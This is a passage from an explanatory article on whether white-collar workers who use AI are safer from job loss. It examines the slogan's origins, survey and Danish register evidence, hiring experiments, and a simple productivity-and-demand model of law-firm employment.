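# "Replaced by someone using AI": white-collar job security and whether expert work is safe

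## Where the two claims come from and what they mean

White-collar work is done mostly at a desk and with information, as in law, accounting, software, administration and the reading of medical scans. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in these fields have had a tool that drafts, summarises, codes and answers questions in ordinary language, and economists, executives and the workers themselves have argued over how many of these jobs will last. Two ideas recur in that argument. One is the slogan that you will lose your job to a person who uses AI, not to AI itself. The other is a picture of work as a pyramid, with simple and junior work at the base and expert judgement at the top, in which AI takes over from the base upward and reaches the top last, if ever. Both ideas are vaguer than they sound, but people tend to find them reassuring, especially in combination, because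 a professional who has learned the tools looks safe on both counts.

### Tasks, jobs and AI exposure

A task is one piece of work, such as summarising a contract. A job is the bundle of tasks an employer pays one person to do. Economists who study automation mostly start from tasks, because machines seldom take over a whole job at once. In a transcript from Brookings (2024), the economist Anton Korinek credits Daron Acemoglu of MIT with making this "task-based model of jobs" usable for analysing automation and AI. If software can do a third of a worker's tasks, the employer can give that worker more of the remaining ones, invent new ones, or merge what is left of three jobs into two, and we can't tell which will happen just by counting tasks.

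AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. A common way of scoring it begins with a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database. Human raters, or a language model standing in for them, read each task and judge whether AI could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. The task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, ½ if the saving needs extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's exposure is then a weighted average,

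$$E = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of task $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the job. Suppose a clerk spends half the week drafting letters (1), three tenths of it searching the firm's records (½) and the rest receiving visitors (0). Exposure comes to 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65.

The 65 percent figure for clerks describes what AI could do, not how many of them will lose their jobs. People may use AI for much less than it could do. Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI*, cites an Anthropic study's estimate that AI could theoretically do most tasks in law, business, engineering and management, yet lawyers and managers still have work. Other measures therefore count the tasks for which people already use AI.

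An exposure score also doesn't measure how people use AI. In automating use, AI does the task in the worker's place, as when a company runs its manuals through a model and stops calling the translator. In complementary use, AI helps a worker who still does the task, as when the translator drafts with the model and then corrects the draft. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made this distinction at Davos in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth*, he described research in which employment fell among young workers in exposed occupations but grew among those who used AI to augment their work. Complementary use doesn't guarantee job security, though. A firm whose translators all work faster with AI may need fewer of them, even if they all use it in a complementary way.

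### The history of the slogan

Such warnings are older than today's AI. In a 1985 article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the writer warned that people who could not understand the language of both computers and management faced slow advancement at best and early retirement at worst. The writer did not mention being replaced by a rival who had those skills.

An early version of the "replaced by someone using AI" claim was about teachers. Michael Trucano, an education-technology specialist at the World Bank, ended a post on the bank's blog, *Will technology replace teachers?*, by predicting that "teachers who use technology will replace those who do not". The World Economic Forum republished the post in February 2015 as *How will technology change teaching?* (Trucano, 2015), so the line is at least that old and may well be older. *Never Send a Teacher to do a Machine’s Job*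 (2015), a blog post by the software vendor Transparent Language, credits a nearly identical sentence to Ray Clifford, long-time chancellor of the Defense Language Institute, but gives no date or source.

Unlike many who came after him, Trucano gave his reasons. He expected software to take attendance, mark tests and handle other routine work, while teachers moved on to things like critical thinking, which he thought machines could not teach. He had also met people with other hopes, including a policymaker who pointed out that computers don't have unions and an entrepreneur who liked online courses because one paid teacher could reach thousands of students. That teacher would replace not only teachers who don't use technology but also most of those who do.

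In radiology the slogan began as a reply to a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton told a New Yorker writer in 2016 that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and not yet looked down, and that it was obvious that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz quoted this forecast at his profession's annual meeting in November 2017 and replied that AI would never replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". He repeated the line in an editorial, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019), which also quotes Hinton's advice that "We should stop training radiologists now."

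Hinton's forecast was about one task, reading scans, but his advice was about the whole job. The advice follows from the forecast only if the rest of the job is unimportant or equally easy to automate (radiologists were still at work when the five years ran out). Langlotz challenged that assumption by comparing the radiologist to an airline pilot, who leaves the monotonous stretches to the autopilot and takes over when a sensor fails. He also noted that the systems of the day could recognise one disease or a small set of them, whereas a catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging findings. This second argument weakens as the software improves. His disclosures list a consulting fee and stock options from AI companies, and research contracts with makers of imaging equipment.

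The general version became famous in May 2023. "AI won't take your job", the trade economist Richard Baldwin said in the World Economic Forum's *Growth Summit 2023* (2023); "it's someone using AI who will take your job". Arab News' *WEF* (2023) reports that he expected AI to change every service job but eliminate few. He called AI "wisdom in a can" that would give more power to all workers, especially average ones, and concluded that "you better learn how to use AI". A year later, he told Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024) that he was not sure he had coined the phrase, and compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill. The person using AI could also be a worker in another country. In an account of a later event at which Baldwin spoke, IMA India argues that generative AI is eroding the barriers of language and skill transfer that have protected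 well-paid service jobs in rich countries.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has probably done the most to spread it since. In the same month as Baldwin's summit, he told graduates in Taipei that AI would not take their jobs but an expert with AI would (Shin, 2023, *Nvidia’s CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work*). At the Milken Institute's conference in May 2025, he said "you're going to lose your job to someone who uses AI" (Fore, 2025, *Nvidia CEO reveals the person who will replace you thanks to AI*). He went further in an interview published in April 2026, which Angelo covers, saying it was likely that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI" and that everybody therefore had to use it. Taken literally, that forecasts job loss on a scale few pessimists have predicted. He can hardly have meant it literally, because two months later Afifi-Sabet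 (2026), in *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense*, quoted him dismissing the idea that AI reduces jobs.

Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so Huang gains when everybody uses AI. In the Taipei speech itself, which DigiTimes transcribed, he predicted that replacing traditional computers with AI computers would open opportunities worth over a trillion dollars. His commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that he is wrong, and people who profit from AI hold both views. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells AI models, said in May 2025 that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, as Fore also reports. According to the writer Cal Newport, Amodei has since shifted towards saying that AI will replace large parts of jobs rather than whole jobs. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has moved the other way.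 He now calls 40 percent of jobs "a very conservative estimate" of what AI will replace, as quoted in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has offered the fullest argument for the slogan. Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers* quotes a talk in Bangkok in which he said that if AI automates 20 to 30 percent of a job, the job will still be there, though "maybe people that use AI will replace people that don't". By September 2026, in Huxiu's *吴恩达：AI改变的是任务而非岗位，技能错位才是年轻人就业难题* (2026), he had raised the share to 30 to 40 percent and added an economic step. As the automated tasks get cheaper, the human part of the job becomes more valuable because the two are needed together. On this view, the programmers in danger are those who still work as they did before ChatGPT. The argument depends on AI being unable to do the rest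 of the job, which Ng's estimates have reduced from 70 to 80 percent to 60 to 70 percent.

### Four claims in one sentence

People who repeat the slogan commit themselves to as many as four claims, and some of these could be true while others are false.

The plainest reading is that AI users beat non-users when they compete for the same job. Testing this would mean following people within an occupation to see whether employers hire, keep and promote users more often. Keen and capable workers tend to pick up new tools early and might have done well regardless, so experiments that give out access at random would provide stronger evidence. The advantage may also be temporary, since it would disappear if everybody used AI, as Huang wants. The head of an events company told Business Insider that he could not employ someone who didn't know how to use Excel, and that he felt the same about basic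 AI tools, but knowing Excel no longer gives anyone an advantage. Romero (2024), in *AI Won't Take Your Job, a Person Using AI Will*, similarly argues that you will replace your own former self, because nearly everyone will end up using AI, often without noticing.

The slogan also implies that one AI user replaces one worker, but the tools' commercial appeal is that one user can do the work of several people. If one lawyer with AI does what three used to do, two lawyers lose their jobs to an AI user even if all three were using AI. The slogan is also an odd way to describe a cut like the one at IBM, whose marketing chief has said that its human-resources staff fell from 800 people to 60 after the company automated repetitive tasks, according to Business Insider. Whether total employment falls depends largely on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the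 price falls by one percent. If cheaper legal advice brings in enough new clients, all three lawyers keep their jobs. Langlotz cited a similar case, in which the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002 while the number of bank tellers rose from 485,000 to 527,000. The relevant evidence is headcounts in occupations where output per worker has jumped.

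Baldwin's lawn mower comparison assumes that a person will still be needed, as a mower needs someone to push it. Hinton denied this for radiology, and it is the claim most sensitive to progress in AI. The direct test compares the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Langlotz wrote in 2019 that people and machines together had performed better than either alone ever since the first diagnostic support systems, but one of the studies he cited for this dates from 1989, and results that old are weak evidence about current models. Where AI alone does as well as the pair, an employer who keeps the person must have some other reason, such as a licensing rule or the wish to have someone to hold responsible.

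Most listeners conclude that learning AI will keep them safe, but this doesn't follow from the slogan's other claims. Even if everyone who loses a job loses it to an AI user, plenty of AI users may lose theirs too. Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes on business strategy, calls the slogan "True, but utterly useless" in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* (2025) and likens it to the Maginot Line, a sound defence against the wrong attack. In CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, the worry is that AI lets less experienced workers match veterans, which lowers the premium on expertise and makes workers interchangeable. This is Baldwin's "wisdom in a can" from the expert's point of view. Beginners may also struggle to use AI well, since the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Fortune that students who lean too heavily on it can miss out on the basic skills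 they need to judge whether its output is right. To test whether learning AI protects workers, researchers could look at occupations where nearly everyone already uses it and see whether employers still cut staff and whether skilled users' pay holds up.

### The pyramid model

The pyramid model is the view that AI takes over the simplest and most junior work first, and expert judgement last or never. People who hold it may be ranking any of three things. Some rank tasks by difficulty, as Trucano did with marking and critical thinking, or as INSEAD Knowledge does in predicting that bankers will write fewer contracts and covenants and act more as advisers. Others rank staff within a firm and expect the trainee to go before the partner, as in Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Economists use the term "seniority-biased change" for technical change that lowers demand for junior workers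 relative to senior ones. A third group ranks whole occupations by skill. Whiting (2023), in *Growth Summit 2023*, reports a World Economic Forum survey in which employers expected clerical and secretarial roles to decline quickly while roles for data analysts and machine-learning specialists grew.

The same person can place differently in these rankings. A first-year lawyer at a large firm has a law degree and a licence, so she is near the top of any ranking of occupations, but she is at the bottom of the firm. Her tasks are mixed, since she may spend the morning sorting documents by relevance and the afternoon working out what an ambiguous clause commits the client to. If law firms stopped hiring people like her and kept their secretaries, the effect would fall at the bottom of the ranking by seniority but near the top of the ranking by occupation. A report that AI "hits the bottom first"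 therefore means little unless it specifies which ranking it uses.

The usual argument that AI will replace juniors before seniors rests on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down in texts, rules and procedures that people can learn from. Tacit knowledge comes through practice and is hard to write down, like an experienced negotiator's sense that the other side is about to walk out. Language models learn mainly from text, and new graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, so juniors look more replaceable. Senior people are expected to do judgement-heavy work, in which the hard part is deciding what to do when rules and facts do not settle it. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that senior people spend most of their time on such work and that what they know has not been written down.

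Langlotz collected several forecasts from 2016 that disputed this order. Two Oxford authors argued that professional work, once divided into its parts, is largely routine and requires less judgement than professionals suppose. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain project, went further and expected AI to replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants. He made this forecast eight years before he took up the slogan in Bangkok. A radiologist trains for over a decade, but much of the job is one kind of task, repeated many times with digital images as input, while an assistant handles a varied mix of small errands, phone calls and favours. Length of training and ease of automation are separate quantities, but the pyramid model assumes that jobs requiring longer training are harder to automate.

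## Do workers who use AI keep jobs that non-users lose?

The strongest figures in the slogan's favour come from the polling company Gallup. In February 2026 it surveyed more than 23,000 US workers, 660 of whom were unemployed because their employers had eliminated their jobs. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* reports that 62 percent of the laid-off were non-users, defined as people who use AI once a year or less, compared with 50 percent of those in work. Frequent users made up 22 percent of the laid-off and 28 percent of those in work. The gap was widest in the technology industry, where Gallup's statistical model put the probability of a layoff at 18 percent for people who used AI less than monthly and about 6 percent for the rest. The Spokesman-Review reported this threefold difference under the headline *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the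 layoff risk*.

The 18 percent estimate is based on a small sample. Technology workers made up 13 percent of the 660 people laid off, or about 86. If half of them seldom used AI, the estimate rests on 43 people, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 13 and 23 percent. The threefold gap would probably remain, but the rates themselves are less certain than the ratio between them. Technology workers were 6 percent of those in work, or roughly 1,340 respondents, so a plain count gives a layoff rate of about 6 percent for the whole industry. That is too low if one group's rate is 6 percent and the other's is 18. Survey weights or the model itself may explain the discrepancy, but the 18 percent is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a programmer who ignores AI will lose her job.

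Gallup also counted people as laid off only if they were still out of work when surveyed. Someone who lost a job in September and started another in January was counted as employed. The gap therefore reflects both the risk of losing a job and the time it takes to find another. AI users might lose jobs as often as anyone else but find new ones faster, which would be a benefit, though not the one described in the slogan.

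### Who uses AI at work

The main problem is selection. Workers who use AI differ from non-users in other ways that affect job security, and a larger sample would not fix that bias.

Workers who use AI differ from those who don't in role, skill, drive and employer. A software company employs recruiters, receptionists and call-centre staff as well as programmers. A survey that goes by industry counts them all as technology workers, but a company that stops growing may let its recruiters go first because it is no longer hiring. Skill and drive differ because keen workers tend to try new tools first. Employers differ because a company that is doing well can pay for AI tools and has less reason to lay people off.

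Gallup's comparison accounts for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Time since the layoff matters because someone who lost a job two years ago had less time to start using AI. The comparison does not account for what people did within their industry, how well they did it or how their employer was doing. James and Pendell acknowledge that "skills differences, role type or other unmeasured factors" may explain the gap.

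Other surveys suggest that these differences are large. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. In the first round, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 37 percent of college graduates and roughly 20 percent of those with a high-school diploma or some college. Use also rose with income, from about 20 percent of people earning under $50,000 to close to 50 percent of those earning over $200,000. A later Gallup survey, described in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), also found that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs already. Comparing people in the same occupation removes only some of these differences, because even there users tend to be younger,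 more educated and male, according to research reviewed in *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026).

When Gallup asked laid-off workers to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, only 1 percent, or about seven people, named AI or automation as the main cause. Most cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the economy. Employers, by contrast, cited AI more than any other reason in one month's job-cut announcements, at about 40 percent of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas quoted in The Spokesman-Review. Gallup's 1 percent is compatible with the slogan, which says that workers are replaced by people using AI and not by AI itself. But it doesn't show that the slogan is true, because a worker who blames restructuring may not know whether the colleague who took over her work uses a chatbot.

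Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, offered two explanations for the link between AI use and keeping a job. AI users may get more done, or employers may be tracking how often people use AI, for example by counting their prompts. Harter thought such tracking was a bad idea because staff would start prompting for show. If the second explanation is right, the slogan would be true at those companies even if AI made nobody more productive.

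### Users' pay and careers in Denmark

Denmark has better data. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked each person's answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024. They chose 11 occupations with high AI exposure: accountants, customer-support staff, financial advisers, human-resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

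Chatbot users also earned more than non-users, but they were already earning that much more before ChatGPT existed. The gap was about 9 percent for users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots and about 4 percent for users without such encouragement, compared with non-users of the same age, sex, experience and occupation whose employers did not encourage use.

Humlum and Vestergaard dealt with this by using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that users averaged 44,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT and 46,000 two years later, while comparable non-users went from 41,000 to 43,000. Users earned 3,000 more at both points, but both groups gained 2,000, so the estimated effect of AI is zero. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which researchers can partly check by looking at whether they did so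 beforehand. In Denmark, users had been on a slightly steeper path before November 2022, so the main estimates also subtract that difference in trend.

Using a chatbot had an estimated effect close to zero on earnings, hours and hourly wages, and the margins of error rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among the people most likely to have gained: daily users, people who had started by late 2023, those who said they saved over an hour a day, and those whose employers encouraged use and supplied both a chatbot and training. No occupation showed a significant effect, including legal professionals, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Workers' own accounts matched the records, with 97.7 percent of users saying that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

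A 2 percent limit is just tight enough to be informative. Tracker figures in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) show that 45.2 percent of US workers used generative AI in May 2026. The time they reported saving came to 2.2 percent of all work hours, or about 5 percent of users' own hours. If Danish users saved a similar amount and their pay had risen in proportion, the study would have detected the rise. If employers had passed on only a third of the gain, pay would have risen by less than 2 percent and the study could have missed it.

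One possible reason the saved time did not raise pay is that it did not raise output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), another survey-based study, found that users who saved more time reported no greater rise in output than users who saved less, and it suggests that some of the time went to leisure. But 85 percent of the Danish users said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks. Humlum and Vestergaard also consider that workers may overestimate how much AI helps them, or may accept the same pay because the work has become easier or more interesting.

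This resembles an older dispute about computers. In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger reported that people who used a computer at work earned more. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 with a paper subtitled "Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?" Humlum and Vestergaard see the same pattern with chatbots, where the pay premium disappears after they adjust for who adopts the tool.

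One difference did appear after ChatGPT's release. Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and by December 2024 they were working more hours in their newest occupation than non-users were, a gap of about 4 percent of a full-time job. Most of the moves were into IT support and office work, where newcomers need no formal credential and can often choose their own tools. There was no such effect in teaching and accountancy, which require years of prior education. The users who moved went into occupations that pay better on average, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

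This is the most favorable finding for the slogan in the Danish data, and it fits the idea that a chatbot can make up for some of the experience a newcomer lacks. But people who have just changed occupation may instead turn to a chatbot because they have so much to learn. Humlum and Vestergaard mention both explanations. The 12 points may also partly reflect the change of occupation itself, because the comparison is with all employed Danes, most of whom did not change, and people often change occupation for better pay, with or without AI.

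The worker survey has a more serious limit as evidence about job loss. Humlum and Vestergaard note in a footnote that everyone they surveyed was employed in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. A legal professional who lost her job in 2023 and left the field could not be in the sample. The survey is therefore good evidence on whether AI users who are still in work have pulled ahead of employed non-users, but poor evidence on who lost their jobs in the first 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

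### Workplaces that encourage AI

The records for whole workplaces fill part of this gap because they include people who left. About 43 percent of employers in the survey encouraged chatbot use, and only about 6 percent banned it. Where employers did nothing, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent did so daily. Encouragement combined with training and a company chatbot raised those shares to 93 and 28 percent. Firms that encouraged use were somewhat younger and more productive than the rest, but these traits explained very little of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so similar firms had often made different choices. Comparing these firms is therefore fairer than comparing keen workers with reluctant ones.

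If employers were replacing non-users with AI users, it should have happened first at workplaces that encouraged AI use. People who worked there before ChatGPT would have lost hours or left, and new people would have taken their places. Humlum and Vestergaard followed these incumbents even after they left. They had lost no hours relative to incumbents from other workplaces and were no more likely to have changed occupation. Total hours did not differ by more than 2 percent. Job turnover did not rise either, but the estimates rule out only increases of more than 0.5 percent of employment a month. An increase of that size, about 6 percent a year, would allow a modest amount of replacement if the incumbents who left had quickly found similar work.

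An even closer test of the slogan is how non-users fare at workplaces that encourage AI use, since the slogan implies that their jobs are at risk. They fared about as well as non-users at workplaces without such a policy, although this comparison, too, covers only people who were still employed in June 2024.

The workplace data are also relevant to the fear that AI is taking entry-level jobs. In Denmark, as in the United States, the number of early-career workers has fallen in several exposed occupations, including the legal professions and software development. But their share of employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI than elsewhere, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that if all of the 43 percent of workplaces that encouraged AI had suffered the largest drop consistent with the data, AI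 adoption would explain 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 percentage points, of a total decline of about 0.6 points. AI adoption therefore explains at most about a quarter of the decline, and the central estimate is that it explains none.

AI could still be responsible. Employers who expect AI to do junior work soon may stop hiring juniors before adopting it, and these firms would be in the comparison group. More generally, difference-in-differences can detect only a gap between the two groups, so the estimate would still be zero if AI had hurt users and non-users equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think this is unlikely, because 99.5 percent of non-users reported no effect on their earnings and because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent.

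The Danish study is the most careful test of the slogan's first claim so far, and it gives the claim little support. But its records stop in December 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. US workers also spent only 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours using AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. At such low levels of use, an imprecise finding of no effect can hide a good deal of job loss, as Meng and Chen (2026) argue for employment estimates generally in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule*.

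More recent evidence on individual workers concerns their expectations. In March 2026 Hartley and colleagues asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. People who used AI at work put the chance at 25 percent on average, against 18 percent for those who did not. If learning AI made people safe, and they knew it, users should have given the lower estimate. Among users in the same broad occupational group and of similar age and education, the expected risk was 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours a week spent using AI.

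The kind of use also mattered. Almost half of the less worried users had AI help them write, compared with about a third of the more worried, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suspect that people who watch AI do the central part of their job learn from experience that it could replace them, while those who use it for drafting see it as a help. The people who follow the slogan's advice most closely feel least protected, but these are fears, not job losses, and the same study found no significant rise in layoffs in exposed occupations through 2025.

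### What employers do with an AI-skilled applicant

The slogan also applies to hiring, since a non-user who is never dismissed can still fail to get the next job. Researchers can run randomized experiments on hiring. They send employers applications that are identical except for the AI skills and randomly choose which version each employer gets, so other differences between applicants or employers cannot explain the result.

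For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent applications from an invented candidate to 1,185 real entry-level vacancies in the United Kingdom, in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. The candidate had a master's degree and a year's experience. In half of the applications, the résumé also listed an online AI course and skills such as machine learning or IBM Watson. Those applications drew 52 interview invitations (8.75 percent) and the others drew 43 (7.28 percent), a difference that could easily be chance.

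The experiment's date and size limit what anyone can conclude from it. Although the paper is from late 2025, the applications went out between March and November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. *Impact of AI Skills on Callback in Job Applications*, the trial's registration (Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, 2021), gives 2 March 2021 as the start date. An employer in 2021 who read "machine learning" on a human-resources assistant's résumé had little idea what she would do with it, whereas an employer today knows what it means to use a chatbot. The experiment could reliably detect only a gain of 4.2 percentage points or more. With a starting rate of about 7 percent, it could miss an advantage of as much as half, so its finding of "no effect" rules out only a very large one.

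Marketing employers invited 16 percent of candidates with AI skills and 7 percent of those without. In engineering the figures were 10 and 4 percent, but in IT the candidates with AI skills did worse, at 5 percent against 10. *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, warns against making much of the favourable results, because when six job functions are tested in two ways, some results are likely to look significant by chance. The IT result, which was not significant, illustrates how much the rates vary in groups this small.

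By contrast, a second British experiment, Drydakis's *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (2024), found that graduates with AI training received more interview invitations. He sent the real CVs of four economics students, two men and two women, to more than 1,300 private firms, according to IZA's *AI capital boosts employment prospects for economics graduates* (2024). Employers invited the men about 54 percent of the time when the CV listed AI training and 28 percent when it didn't. For the women, the figures were 50 and 32 percent. The students' AI knowledge came from their education, which may have impressed employers more than an online course would. The experiment covers only economics, so it doesn't show whether the same is true in law or administration.

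In a more recent study, Fabian Stephany and co-authors (2026) also found gains, but no real jobs were at stake. They had 1,700 recruiters judge made-up candidates, and AI skills raised the chance of an interview invitation by 8 to 15 percentage points. Firpo and colleagues would easily have detected an effect that large. The five years between the experiments may fully explain the difference in results, since employers became much keener on AI over that period, but recruiters also behave differently in a survey than they do at work.

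Firpo and colleagues showed their résumés to 771 professionals with hiring experience and asked how many of 50 employers had invited each candidate. The professionals guessed about 31 for the résumé with AI skills and 29 for the other, but the actual rate was about four in 50 for both. They also expected AI skills to give an advantage of more than 5 percentage points, while the measured advantage was 1.5 points and the true one may be zero.

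Survey answers can differ from real hiring decisions for several reasons. Survey participants read the résumé with care (95 percent of the professionals could recall which version had the AI skills), while a recruiter with 200 applications may skim. A real interview takes up an afternoon and a place that could go to someone else, whereas participants give up nothing by inviting an imaginary candidate. They may also give answers that make them look up to date. Real employers also have worries that a survey hardly covers, such as whether a highly qualified assistant will ask for more money or leave within the year. The professionals did rate the candidate with AI skills as slightly more overqualified and slightly weaker in social skills.

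It seems likely that AI skills help an applicant today, but the results of these experiments differ too widely to show by how much. An invitation to interview also doesn't show that the applicant would get the job or keep it. We would learn more from a test with real vacancies in 2026, using the AI skills that office workers now have, than from any of these experiments.

### The advantage as use spreads

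AI users have an advantage only while other workers don't use AI, and non-users are becoming fewer. The share of US workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 26 percent in late 2024, according to figures Henseke cites, to 40.7 percent in November 2025 and 45.2 percent in May 2026. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), published by a technology trade association, reports that 75 percent of US adults have used it for some purpose, up from 45 percent two years earlier, and that 30 percent use it every day. Europe was behind, at least in 2024, when use at work was 12 percent overall in Henseke's own data from 35 countries and ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter.

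How widely AI has spread depends on what counts as use. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a survey by Gallup and two non-profit groups, which found that 28 percent of US employees use AI at least weekly. That is well below 45 percent because many people who have used AI for work do so only occasionally. Use is already common in the group that matters most for white-collar jobs. Nearly half of Americans with graduate degrees used AI at work two years ago, as did the great majority of workers at Danish employers that fully promoted it.

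In the Danish study, the heaviest AI users and those who reported the largest benefits had gained no more in pay than other users by the end of 2024. Once everybody has a chatbot, the people who use it well may still replace those who use it badly, and a worker who spends ten minutes a week with AI has not learned all it can do.

A little arithmetic shows what happens to a user's protection even if the slogan is right. Take Gallup's finding for technology workers at face value, so that non-users are three times as likely as users to lose their jobs, and let $s$ be the share of workers who use AI, $u$ a user's risk and $r$ the average risk across the workforce. Then

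$$r = s\,u + (1-s)\,3u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{r}{3-2s}.$$

Suppose employers lay off 6 percent of their staff however many of them use AI, and non-users are always three times as likely as users to lose their jobs. When a quarter of workers use AI, a user's risk is 6/(0.25 + 3 × 0.75), or 2.4 percent. It rises to 2.9 percent when 45 percent use AI, 5 percent when 90 percent do, and 6 percent when everyone does, the same as if nobody did. The advice to learn AI is sound for any one person who hasn't, but each person who takes it slightly raises the risk for those who already use AI. Once everyone uses it, a user's risk depends only on the overall layoff rate, $r$, and so on how many people employers still want.

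## How higher output per worker changes the number of jobs

If all 30 lawyers at a firm use AI well, none has an edge over the others from using it, but the firm may still end up with only 20. How many it keeps depends on how much more work each lawyer gets through and how much more work clients bring in once legal work is cheaper.

### Output per worker

Let $s$ be the share of working time that goes on tasks AI can speed up, and $k$ the number of times faster those tasks become. An hour's work then takes $1-s$ hours for the part that AI leaves alone and $s/k$ hours for the rest, so output per worker rises by the factor

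$$A = \frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}.$$

If half the work goes three times as fast, an hour of work takes 30 + 10 = 40 minutes and $A$ is 1.5. The firm could then handle its old caseload with 20 lawyers.

The work that AI leaves alone puts a ceiling on the gain. Even if AI did its half instantly, $A$ would only reach 2 and the firm would still need 15 lawyers. It matters more how widely AI can be of use. If AI tripled the speed of 90 percent of the work, $A$ would be 2.5 and 12 lawyers would be enough. (Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.)

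### How much more work clients buy

Assume for now that lawyers' time is the firm's only cost, that their pay stays the same, and that the firm passes the whole saving on to clients. The price of legal work then falls to $1/A$ of its old level, a cut of one third in this example. If demand elasticity is $e$ at every price, clients buy $A^e$ times as much work. Dividing that by the rise in output per lawyer gives the change in employment:

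$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \frac{A^e}{A} = A^{e-1}.$$

With $A$ = 1.5, the results are:

| Demand elasticity | Work clients buy | Employment | Lawyers, from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × | 0.67 × | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 × | 0.82 × | 24 or 25 |
| 1 | 1.50 × | 1.00 × | 30 |
| 1.5 | 1.84 × | 1.22 × | 37 |

The formula leaves out differences in how well lawyers use AI. Those differences may determine which lawyers leave, but at an elasticity of 0.5, five or six of the 30 would have to leave even if all of them were expert AI users.

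How much demand grows when prices fall probably varies a good deal within law. A company facing a lawsuit needs only one defence, however cheap it becomes, but a tenant who could never afford a lawyer may hire one if prices fall.

The assumptions about cost and price lead to a high estimate of employment. Suppose salaries are only 60 percent of the firm's costs and the rest is rent, insurance and software. Cutting the labour cost of each case by a third then lowers the price by only 20 percent, and employment falls by 7 percent even at an elasticity of 1.5. Demand would need an elasticity of about 1.8 for the firm to keep all 30 lawyers. The cost of the AI raises that threshold further.

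If labour is the only cost but the firm passes on just half of the saving, the price falls by a sixth and employment drops by 12 percent at an elasticity of 1.5. A firm that keeps charging its old fees gives clients no reason to buy more, so it needs only 20 lawyers whatever the elasticity. This is true whether the partners keep the saving as profit or pay it out in higher salaries. More jobs survive when clients get the saving, but keeping those jobs is then the lawyers' only benefit.

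Other omitted factors favour the lawyers. Demand may grow because clients are richer or regulations more complicated, and lawyers may use the saved time to do better work that clients would pay more for. Clients who save on legal fees also spend the money on something else, which helps the economy as a whole more than it helps a lawyer who has to retrain. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) lists this shift in spending among the ways a technology can create employment, along with the invention of new tasks and occupations.

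### Choudary's typists, factories and musicians

In *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, Choudary objects mainly that the slogan presents job loss as competition between workers, when the whole way of organising the work may change. The post promotes his own book and contains almost no figures, but three of its cases are hard to dismiss.

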